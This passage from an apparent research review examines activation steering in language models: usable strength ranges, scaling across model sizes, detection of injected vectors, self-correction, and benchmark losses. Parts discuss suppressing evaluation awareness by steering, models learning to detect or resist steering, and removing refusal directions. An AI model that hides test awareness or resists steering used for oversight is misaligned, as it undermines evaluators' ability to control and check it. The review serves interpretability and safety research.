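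In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in open models with 500 concepts. They tried α values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and the best setting was α = 4 at layer 37. They traced the reports to features that respond more strongly to larger injections and suppress the features that produce the default answer of "No". Since these features' response grows steadily with strength, the decline at high strength more likely comes from general damage to the model than from a failure to detect the injection.

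Macar and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction raised detection at α = 2 from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. The edit also lowered the highest usable steering strength, and they had to work at α = 2 because the edited model lost coherence above it.

Detection doesn't depend much on the sign of the vector either. Anthropic's researchers found that subtracting a concept vector at strength 4 worked about as well as adding one, so the two effects would largely cancel in a slope like Tan's.

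### Which ranges can be compared

The raw values of α in these studies span four orders of magnitude. The largest come from *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which used vectors for skeptical or critical characters to reduce sycophancy. In Gemma, these vectors first outperformed random ones at a coefficient of about 1,000, and their advantage was largest at 2,000. In Qwen, the comparable coefficient was about 200, and some vectors degraded the output by 500.

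| Study and target | Model and layer | What α multiplies | Strengths | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak, 50 behaviors | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | difference of means | peak at low to moderate values between 1 and 20 | trait score from GPT-4.1 |
| Yap, autonomy | Qwen 3.5 35B, layer 22 | vector of length 10.58 | works at 2 and 3, collapsed at 5 | tool calls |
| Yap, tool use | Qwen 3.5 35B, layer 21 | vector of length 23.84 | still works at 3, the highest tested | tool calls |
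| Yap, deference | Qwen 3.5 35B, layer 15 | vector of length 28.54 | changes behavior at 2, collapsed at 3 | tool calls |
| Khan and colleagues, refusal features | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | decoder direction | most thresholds between 2 and 5, no upper limit measured | refusal rate up 10 points |
| Louapre, Eiffel Tower | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | decoder direction of length 1 | 5 to 10, best at 8.5 | combined judge scores |
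| Frising and Balcells, Big Five | Llama 3.3 70B, all layers, one token | regression direction | coherent up to 0.4 in either direction | reading the output |
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Claude Opus 4.1, about two thirds up | concept vector | best at 2 and 4 | correct report of the injected concept |
| Macar and colleagues, injected concepts | Gemma 3 27B, layer 37 | concept vector | best at 4 | correct report of the injected concept |
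| *Playing Devil's Advocate*, sycophancy | Gemma and Qwen | persona vector | about 2,000 in Gemma, 200 in Qwen | comparison with random vectors |

Only a few of these rows are directly comparable. Yap's autonomy and tool-use vectors act at neighboring layers of one model, and their lengths are known. The Eiffel Tower feature has a known relative dose of about 0.5, compared with rough estimates of 0.2 to 0.3 for Yap's vectors. Louapre steered the same layer of the same model family as Bas and Novak, but their values of α aren't comparable without the lengths of the 50 vectors. The Big Five limit of 0.4 isn't necessarily a small dose, because the vector is added at all 80 layers, so the pushes accumulate, and because a regression direction can have any length.

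Dividing the strength at the upper end of the usable range by the strength at the lower end gives a measure of width that doesn't depend on the unit. For the Eiffel Tower feature, this ratio is about 10/5 = 2. For autonomy, a clear effect begins between α = 1 and 2 and the collapse comes between 3 and 5, so the ratio is between 1.5 and 5. For deference, it is below 3. These ratios use different criteria, but they suggest that the upper end of a usable range is often only a small multiple of the strength at which the behavior first appears.

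The usable range can also end abruptly. In one of Pinto's agent experiments, the measured response was 0.995 at a strength of 30 and −0.005 at 43. The fitted curve sloped downward with its midpoint at 37, so the midpoint did not show where the behavior began.

The usual grids of strengths can miss ranges with ratios this small. A grid that doubles at each step, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, places at most one point inside a range whose upper end is less than twice its lower end. If the range runs from 4.5 to 7.5, the grid misses it, and the experimenter sees no effect at 4 and broken text at 8. Failing to steer a behavior is therefore weak evidence that it can't be steered, unless the sweep used small steps between the last strength with no effect and the first one with broken output.

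## Comparisons of models of different sizes and families

Results are mixed on whether larger models tolerate more steering. In Llama 3, the useful range of α was about three times as wide in the model with 70 billion parameters as in the one with 8 billion. In a small test on Gemma 3, larger models had narrower useful ranges, and the largest models had none.

### Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters

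Hao and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3 70B Instruct toward the same personality traits, political leanings and safety-relevant behaviors such as honesty and power-seeking. They tested the models on two-option questions from the dataset used to derive the vectors, and stopped at α = ±10 because stronger steering produced gibberish. The share of answers that matched the behavior rose with steering strength only between 0 and 2 in the 8B model, but between 0 and 6 in the 70B model. They wrote that the larger model's curve looks like "a horizontally scaled version" of the smaller model's, with the same peak and less damage at high strength.

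Stretching a curve along the α axis widens the range between where a behavior appears and where the text breaks, but leaves the ratio of those two points unchanged. If the behavior appeared at α = 0.5 and the text broke at 2 in the small model, a threefold stretch would move these points to 1.5 and 6, and the ratio would still be 4. We would see the same stretch if the 70B model's vector were only a third as long relative to its residual stream. Hao and colleagues left the ratio of vector length to stream length for future work, so their sweeps don't show whether the larger model tolerates steering better or was steered less strongly relative to its residual stream.

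Their other tests gave mixed results. They had a language model write 540 new questions resembling ordinary requests, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored the replies. Coherence fell much faster in the 8B model as steering grew stronger. But steering barely changed the target behaviors on these questions, so this test compares only the damage from steering, not its benefits.

On MMLU, steering at a strength of α = 2 hurt the larger model more. With vectors built from 89 examples, the 8B model scored 3.7 percent above its unsteered level and the 70B model scored 8.4 percent below. With vectors built from a single example, the 8B model's score fell 31 percent and the 70B model's fell 60 percent. These figures cover only one strength, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that larger models resist degradation better.

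### The argument that the range will close

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that the range of effective steering strengths will narrow. Larger models increasingly recover from weak steering, while strong steering still damages them. If the range keeps narrowing, eventually no strength will work. The post mainly concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers try to suppress by steering. It argues that steering could stop working soon because evaluation awareness went from first signs in March 2024 to a serious problem for outside testers by September 2025. This argument is weak because the speed at which one ability develops is little evidence of how fast another will develop.

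For the post, Claude also ran a test on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. It asked each model what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in the sentence "The caracara is a(n) …". At each steering strength, Claude measured the share of replies that contained "owl" and the share of five simple Python problems that the model got wrong. The usable range was the gap between these two curves.

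The smaller models could be steered into the wrong answer while they could still write code, but the larger ones became incoherent first. Follow-up tests on the three smaller models used two more questions, with vectors that contrasted a wrong answer with the right one: Sydney with Canberra, and Venus with Mercury. Again, the range of steering strengths that worked was narrower in the larger of these models. The planet question was the easiest of the three questions to steer.

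Three questions are a very small sample, each vector came from one pair of words, and a score on five problems can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Counting the word "owl" also counts replies that deny the bird is an owl. The owl-minus-hawk vector doesn't involve the right answer, "falcon", so it could favor "owl" over "hawk" and still leave "falcon" ahead of both.

A false fact is also an unusual target, because larger models tend to be more accurate about facts. Suppose that each unit of α adds 1 to the log-odds of the wrong answer over the right one, and that every model's text breaks down at α = 5. If a small model's log-odds initially favor the right answer by 2, the usable range of α is 2 to 5. If a large model's favor it by 6, the text breaks down before the wrong answer becomes more likely, so there is no usable range, even though the vector works equally well in both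 models. For a behavior such as sycophancy, a larger model need not start further from the target.

In the discussion under the post, the author similarly suggested that larger models probably store facts more redundantly, across more layers, and remained worried that steering becomes harder with size. One reader objected that simple added vectors may push larger models off-manifold, while better methods would not. Another reported that steering through the model's weights showed no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

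### Self-correction in mid-answer

The best evidence that models recover from steering comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues' *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They steered five models toward sparse autoencoder features unrelated to the prompt, such as body positions when the prompt asked for an explanation of probability. The steering continued at every token. A judge counted the replies in which the model explicitly started again ("wait, that's not right") and then gave a better answer.

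Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B started again in 3.8 percent of 4,877 replies. Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters each did so in less than 1 percent. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 replies.

The 70B model successfully corrected itself in 3.8 percent of its replies, and recovery at this rate barely changes the lower end of the usable range. When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the rate rose to 14.8 percent.

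Self-correction also depends on steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues calibrated α separately for each feature so that the first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. In a separate sweep, self-correction was most common slightly below this threshold. Stronger steering produced repetitive text, and the model recovered less often. This matches the forum post's account, in which the model recovers from weak steering, and damage to its output limits how strongly it can be steered.

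Reading its own off-topic text is enough to prompt the model to start again, so it doesn't need to detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic replies. It started again in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of these corrections succeeded. Continued steering made restarts rarer, at 2 to 3 percent of cases, and less successful, at about 50 percent.

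On-topic context explains only about half of the improvement in relevance after the model corrects itself. Steered text averaged 8.7 on a relevance score with no on-topic text before it, 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction.

The size comparison relies on one large model, the 70B. The 27B Gemma self-corrected no more than we would expect if size had no effect. McKenzie and colleagues also steered the 70B model at a different depth, 41 percent of the way through its layers, compared with 48 to 62 percent in the others. They chose that layer because it gave clearer self-correction, and they say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training.

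Weak steering could also lose its effect in larger models even if they don't correct themselves. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed an early-layer activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. In the OLMo and Qwen2 families, which they tested up to 7 billion parameters, the jump was sharper in larger models. A steering vector too weak to leave the first stable region would do little, and a slightly stronger one could have a large effect. However, moving between two natural activations differs from adding a steering vector. They also found Gemma to be an exception, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain the Gemma 3 test.

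### Detecting the steering

Larger models might learn to resist steering if they could detect it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) injected concept vectors into seven models and asked the models whether they detected anything. They then fine-tuned the models to detect injections and tested them on 121 new concepts. They also steered five of the models toward wrong answers on 150 factual questions, at strengths from 4 to 32. The table gives the results before and after fine-tuning.

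| Model | Detection, before | Detection, after | Wrong answers induced, before | Wrong answers induced, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | not tested | not tested |
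| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |

Before training, models of every size rarely detected steering, and the 70B Llama did worse than the 8B one. After training, the larger model did better within both the Qwen and the Llama families, but the 9B Gemma beat the 70B Llama. All five models also gave the induced wrong answer more often after training, so detecting steering did not make them more resistant to it.

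Before training, steering induced the wrong answer in 24.2 percent of trials in the 7B Qwen 2.5 model and 21.2 percent in the 32B model. This difference is much smaller than the forum post's test of false facts would suggest. These averages include strengths at which the text had already broken down, so they don't show the range of strengths that worked for each model.

Small models' reports of injected concepts need particular care. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made small models more inclined to answer yes to any question, which fully explained their apparent detections. Very large models still have an upper limit on usable injection strength. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that coherence fell as injection strength increased in both Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

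### How activation length imitates tolerance

Comparisons at one raw strength can make steering appear to weaken or strengthen with size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that the effect on refusal shrank from the 7B to the 13B to the 70B chat model. They fitted the peak effect with

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

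where x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all of the decline comes between 7B and 13B. It also has three adjustable constants for three models, so the fit can't confirm that the decline is exponential.

Ali and colleagues suspect that the additional computation in larger models "drowns out" the vector. The effect at a fixed strength would also decline if a larger model simply needed a larger α to respond just as much, which would stretch its curve sideways, as in Llama 3. In the Pythia family, however, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the average effect grew about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, leveling off from 2.8 billion.

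*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how raw units can create such a trend. With unscaled vectors at a fixed strength and layer, the effect of steering rose steadily across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the vector's length varied from 12 to 27 percent of the residual stream's length, with no clear relation to model size. At α = 2, these fractions would give relative doses of 0.24 and 0.54. Aparin and Gaintseva's angle experiment found much higher perplexity at a dose near 0.54 than at one near 0.24. One model could therefore look more robust than another only because the same α gave it a smaller relative dose.

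Wu and colleagues then set each strength as a fraction of the residual stream's norm, chose each model's layer and strength using some concepts, and tested on others. The trend across the Qwen3 models was no longer significant. The effect, a difference in log-probability between words for the target concept and words for a control concept, rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95 percent interval −0.11 to 0.73). That slope adds up to about 1.4 over the whole range of sizes, while the effect ranged from 6.9 to 17.2 across models. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a moderate trend could easily go undetected in data this uneven.

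Differences between families were larger. Among models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the effect was 7.0 in Ministral, 11.0 in Llama 3.1, 13.2 in Qwen3 and 21.0 in Gemma 2. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports similar unevenness for three other steering methods, tested on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

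These results concern how strongly steering works, not whether the text is still usable, which neither Wu's measure nor log-odds indicates.

### How post-training imitates tolerance

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can change how far steering shifts a behavior in each direction. In all three Llama 2 models, Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering toward it. They suggest that post-training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum, so it had more room to decrease than to increase. If a developer trained its larger model to refuse more firmly, that model would seem harder to steer toward refusal for reasons unrelated to its size.

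In the detection experiment, the upper limit on steering strength changed while model size stayed fixed. At α = 32, 55 percent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. After detection training, the model stayed fluent under the same steering, although it often gave the wrong answers that the steering aimed for. In Wu's comparison, the Qwen models were base models, while the Llama, Ministral and Gemma models were instruction-tuned, so the differences between families partly reflect different training.

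### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Comparing models at the same relative dose η accounts for differences in activation length. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, for example, swept Gemma up to α = 5,000 but Qwen only up to 500 because Qwen's activations were shorter. Even at the same η, steering can damage models by very different amounts, as Sadeghi and Becker found when they compared Gemma with Llama and Qwen.

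Models of different sizes can be compared at steering strengths chosen by how much they degrade each model's output. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) sets each vector's strength so that cross-entropy rises by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65 whatever its starting value. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 of the typical activation size and keeps the highest one at which the incoherence score is at most 10 percent. Either rule would define the upper end of the strength range in the same way for every model.

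Steering depth should be comparable too, but a single fractional depth may not suit every model. Hao's best layers were 47 percent of the way up the 8B model and 36 percent up the 70B model. Wu's best depth was about 80 percent in every Qwen3 model, but that was the deepest setting searched, so the optimum may be deeper. When Wu and colleagues fixed the depth at two thirds and η at 1, the share of concepts that passed their tests varied between 25 and 88 percent across the five models. It is fairer to search the same fractional depths in every model, choose the best depth for each on separate prompts, and report it.

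The models should also start from similar log-odds for the behavior, or a stronger initial preference will look like resistance to steering. With these factors fixed, the ratio of the range's upper end to its lower end would show whether the range narrows. If model size only stretches the curve, the ratio would be the same at every size. If the forum post's argument is right, the ratio should fall toward 1 as models get larger.

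## Capability benchmarks under steering

The highest usable steering strength depends on how much damage one will accept. Broken text is easy to spot, but a steered model can also write fluently while doing worse at arithmetic or recalling facts. Running capability benchmarks such as MMLU with and without steering can reveal these losses.

### Capability losses reported in 2024

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports experiments that steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and political ideology, each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The researchers called this middle range a "sweet spot" and were surprised that all 29 features shared it. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions.

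The researchers tested only nine strengths over a span of 40, so the edges of this range are approximate. They also estimated accuracy by sampling ten answers per question, which adds enough noise to hide a small loss of accuracy within the range.

Steering within the sweet spot still had unintended effects that MMLU doesn't measure. Steering a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percent, compared with 4 percent for a feature about immigration itself.

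*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce the damage at a given strength by fine-tuning the model before steering it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues summarize the losses the paper found at high strength as roughly equivalent, in some cases, to halving pre-training compute. During fine-tuning, the team added a random steering vector at a random strength for each steered batch of text and penalized the model when its predictions differed from those of the original, unsteered model. They left other batches unsteered to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. In theory, this training could also teach the model to ignore the intended effect of steering, but the team found this less of a problem in practice.

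O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that strengthening a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made the model refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning.

### Choosing a strength within a budget

Raj first fixed the acceptable loss, then looked for the largest change in behavior within that limit. The experiments covered Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The seven behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopic reward and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Adding and subtracting each vector in each model gives 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 cases.

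The procedure for each case was as follows:

1. Build a difference-of-means vector at every layer from one part of the behavior questions.
2. Choose a layer with a separate set of questions. Raj scanned all layers at α = −1 and 1, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one. The chosen layer had the largest combined effect of adding and subtracting.
3. At that layer, measure accuracy on three benchmarks at every strength: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a scene).
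4. Among the strengths within the loss budget, take the one that changes the behavior most. If none qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
5. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new behavior questions and new benchmark questions.

The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points of accuracy. Raj applied them to the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy, which is stricter than applying them to the measured change. To estimate the interval, Raj resampled the questions 10,000 times, always keeping the steered and unsteered answers to a question together. The benchmark with the worst lower bound decides:

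C(α) = smallest lower bound among the three benchmarks

α is allowed if C(α) ≥ −budget

Here is how the rule works on made-up results for one behavior:

| α | Gain in behavior score | C(α), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 0.11 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −7.0 |

A budget of 1 point selects α = 0.5, a budget of 3 selects α = 1, and a budget of 5 selects α = 1.5. The measured losses could be much smaller than the figures in the last column, because C(α) also includes the uncertainty.

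Raj chose the layer based only on its effect on behavior. Another layer might have given nearly the same gain with less damage, so the results may not show each model's best trade-off.

### How many settings survived the retest

A frozen setting passed if the behavior still moved in the intended direction, with a confidence interval above zero, and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget on the new questions.

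| Budget | Cases left unsteered | Cases steered | Survived the retest | Survivors as a share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The gain in behavior was almost the same on new questions. Over the 109 distinct settings that Raj selected at any budget, the gain averaged 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the new ones. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their effect on behavior, but only 9 kept their benchmark scores within the budget.

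Much of this failure rate probably comes from the size of the tests. When steering changes accuracy only slightly, the margin between the measured change and its lower bound is roughly

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(d / n)

where n is the number of questions and d is the share of questions on which steering turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Raj used 1,500 MMLU questions for selection. If steering flips 4 percent of them, half in each direction, accuracy doesn't change at all, but the margin is 1.0 point. The lower bound then sits right at the limit, and a harmless vector can fail. With a 3-point budget, steering would have to flip about 35 percent of the answers before the margin alone broke the limit. Raj also cautions that the low survival at 1 point may reflect conservative bounds.

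The selection rule makes retest failures more likely because it tends to pick a strong setting that only just passed, and some of those settings passed by luck. A setting whose true performance is exactly at the limit would pass a fresh test of one benchmark about half of the time, and it has to pass three. The held-out set for ARC-Challenge also has fewer questions than the selection set (1,172 instead of 1,418), which widens its interval by about 10 percent.

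Survival rates are also a poor measure of how far a model can be steered, because a setting that barely changes the model is more likely to pass. At the 3-point budget, Qwen had the most survivors, 12 of 14, and Mistral the fewest, 8 of 14. But Mistral's selected settings moved behavior by 0.163 on average over all budgets, about twice as much as Qwen's 0.081.

The benchmark that limited steering strength was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag in the other three models, so a budget based only on MMLU would have allowed stronger steering in some cases.

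### Ruling out a general disturbance

A change in behavior could come from disturbing the model in any way at all. Raj tested this at all 109 settings with three kinds of replacement vector, using 20 vectors of each kind per setting:

- random vectors of the same length as the learned one
- vectors built from the same examples after swapping the two answers in a randomly chosen half of the pairs, on average
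- random vectors scaled to change the model's next-token predictions on 48 unrelated prompts by about as much as the learned vector did

All three kinds of replacement barely moved the behavior. The third comparison is the most demanding because it matches the disturbance the vector causes, not just its length. The matched vectors had their largest effect in Llama 2, where they moved behavior by 0.014, compared with 0.168 for the learned vectors.

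Individual vectors from swapped answers sometimes came closer to matching the learned vector. In Llama 3.1, the learned vector beat nearly all of its 20 swapped counterparts at only 53 percent of the settings. This is probably because an average over randomly swapped answers still points partly along the learned vector or partly against it. Some of these vectors therefore have a sizable effect by chance, even though they have no effect on average.

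Raj's controls establish that the direction matters for the behavior. Raj measured only how the controls affected behavior, so the results don't show whether a random vector would lower benchmark scores as much.

### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two abilities that the budget did not cover. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 6.6 percent, an increase of about 0.06 in cross-entropy.

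Only 14 of the 56 drops in math accuracy were clearly distinguishable from zero. Each of the 64 questions is worth 1.6 points, and if steering flips a fifth of the answers, the margin in the formula above is 11 points, so most of the individual results are too imprecise to interpret alone. But if steering had no effect, only one or two of the 56 intervals would lie entirely below zero by chance, so 14 is strong evidence that steering reduced accuracy in at least one condition. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because all conditions used the same 64 questions.

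These averages cover every setting that Raj froze at the 3-point budget, including the 15 that failed the retest. The 40 that passed may have lost less.

Math accuracy may have fallen more because the model had to write out a solution, where early mistakes could compound as they do in other long replies. In the three protected benchmarks, it only chose among given answers or continuations. Larger relative doses η also went with larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for the rise in cross-entropy and 0.57 for the drop in math accuracy. Theory predicts that cross-entropy rises with the square of α when α is small, so a small reduction in strength could avoid a good part of the loss.

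Limiting how much steering may lower benchmark scores doesn't protect the model's other behaviors either. Raj steered one behavior at a relative dose of 0.20 and measured the other six, at seven depths in each model. The cosine between two behaviors' vectors weakly predicted which way the second behavior would move (ρ = 0.29), but not how far. These side effects were largest at about 42 percent of the model's depth, where they averaged 0.036 on the probability scale, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at other depths. This was also the depth that usually worked best for steering in the three 32-layer models, where Raj's selection procedure chose layer 13 for 15 of the 21 vectors.

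### Free text under the same budget

Raj measured behavior for the budget with two-option questions, and the same settings had mixed results in free text. The free-text test used 24 prompts each for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and a language model scored every reply from 0 to 4 for the behavior.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
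| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, and the effect was larger on questions about language research than on political ones. Refusal fell when Raj subtracted the vector but didn't rise when Raj added it, even though the unsteered score was well below the maximum.

When the model wrote freely, hallucination rose whether the vectors were added or subtracted. On 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the same vectors shifted answers in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions, so they do carry information about hallucination. A plausible explanation for the rise in free writing is that any disturbance causes a model to invent more, and that this outweighs the benefit of subtracting the vector.

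A lower score also doesn't always show how the answers changed. Without steering, Llama 3.1 declined to say how to avoid paying taxes. With the refusal vector subtracted, it still declined at first, but then listed legal ways to reduce a tax bill, such as maximizing deductions. Raj picked this example for contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that weakening refusal can make the answer to an ambiguous question more helpful.

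Raj first limited replies to 2,056 tokens and reran any that reached the limit with 4,096. Twelve replies still didn't finish, all from Llama 3.1. These were 7 of the 24 replies with the refusal vector subtracted and 5 of the 24 with the hallucination vector added. Refusals are short, so steering away from refusal may also make the model less likely to end its reply. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the other models finished.

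Raj removed these twelve prompts from the scoring under all three conditions. The comparison stays fair for the remaining prompts, but the average scores for Llama 3.1 leave out its worst failures. Although the setting had met the 3-point budget on all three benchmarks at selection, a user would not consider it usable if nearly a third of prompts got endless answers.

### Accuracy, coherence and behavior in the same replies

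Benchmarks and behavior tests usually run on different prompts, so they don't show whether the replies that display the behavior are also the ones that have wrong answers. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, scored both on the same replies. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason through 171 MMLU questions while following one of 14 style requests, such as being funny, concise or empathetic.

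The researchers steered the model with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. It generates contrasting examples from a written request, finds sparse autoencoder features that separate them, and sets values for those features. They compared it with putting the request in the prompt, with doing both, and with a control that did neither. GPT-4o-mini rated behavior and coherence, each out of 5.

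| Model and measure | Control | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behavior | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behavior | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points in the 8B model and 12 points in the 70B model. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. Their table supports a weaker claim, because prompting moved the average behavior score by only 0.20 in the 8B model and 0.02 in the 70B model. An instruction that changes behavior so little should also have little effect on accuracy. A fair comparison would use a stronger prompt, or weaker steering, so that both methods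 changed behavior by the same amount.

The averages also combine very different target styles. Answers to exam questions already sound professional and analytical, so steering toward those styles had little to add. Humor and emotion were almost absent from the control replies, and steering toward them did the most damage. In the 8B model, steering toward humor left accuracy at 32 percent and coherence at 1.4. Steering toward an educational style cut accuracy to 25 percent, the expected score from guessing on four-option questions.

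Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply without a properly marked answer as wrong. Their accuracy figures therefore combine wrong answers with missing ones, and a model that still knows the material could score very low. Replies with the lowest coherence rating were right 30 to 35 percent of the time, and those with the highest rating 70 to 90 percent. Across individual replies, coherence and accuracy correlated at only about 0.3 in both models, and difficult questions could lower both scores without any damage from steering.

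The study's most important limitation is that it tested only one steering strength, Goodfire's default, which could be far above the best strength for each model. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the default might be stronger for the 8B model than for the 70B. The 70B model's smaller losses are therefore weak evidence that size helps.

### Comparing methods over a range of strengths

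Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the steering strength in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 concepts. A judge rated how clearly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. To measure side effects, they rescaled eleven measures to a common range and averaged them. These included fluency, MMLU, math, reading comprehension, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

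For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the effect on the concept. No activation steering method made the concept show up more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also doing more damage. The best results came from methods that train their vectors. One of these, which adjusts its strength for each token, raised the concept score by 1.3 in the 9B model, with an average rescaled loss of 0.12.

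The plain difference of means did much worse. In the 2B model, at the strength that gave the best overall score, it raised concept expression by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26, compared with 0.96 and 0.01 for prompting. Most dose-response curves in the steering literature use the difference of means, so they may make the range of usable strengths look narrower than it has to be.

Very weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, the improvement disappeared or scores fell below the unsteered baseline. This is expected when a model is not perfectly trained for a test, because its loss then has a nonzero slope at α = 0.

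The ranking depends on choices that Yang and colleagues could have made differently. They gave the eleven measures equal weight, although a user who cares mostly about math would give math more weight. They also steered both models at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but only halfway through the 9B model.

### Finding a usable strength

The following procedure adds Raj's freeze and retest to the two-step search that Taimeskhanov and colleagues proposed, along with steps to guard against the failures above:

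1. **Divide the data.** Use separate questions for building the vector, choosing the layer and strength, and the final test. Do the same for the benchmarks.
2. **Bound the range.** Raise α until the text breaks down, separately for adding and subtracting. Generate replies of realistic length and record how many end too early, repeat themselves or never end. Then fill in the range below that point with small steps, and record η so that others can compare the result.
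3. **Set the budget before looking at the results.** Name the benchmarks and the acceptable loss on each. Include at least one task in which the model has to write a long answer, and the other behaviors that must not change.
4. **Check that the tests are large enough.** If steering flips 10 percent of the answers, keeping the margin to 1 point takes about 3,800 questions. With fewer questions, a 1-point budget mostly measures noise.
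5. **Choose and freeze.** Take the strength with the largest change in behavior whose lower bounds stay within the budget, and accept α = 0 if nothing qualifies. The next weaker strength is often a better choice, because a setting at the edge of the budget is likely to fail the retest.
6. **Retest once.** Run the frozen setting on the questions kept for this purpose. If it fails, another attempt needs new questions, since choosing again after seeing the results would turn the final test into part of the selection.
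7. **Compare with a prompt.** Write an instruction that produces a similar change in behavior and measure its losses on the same tests.

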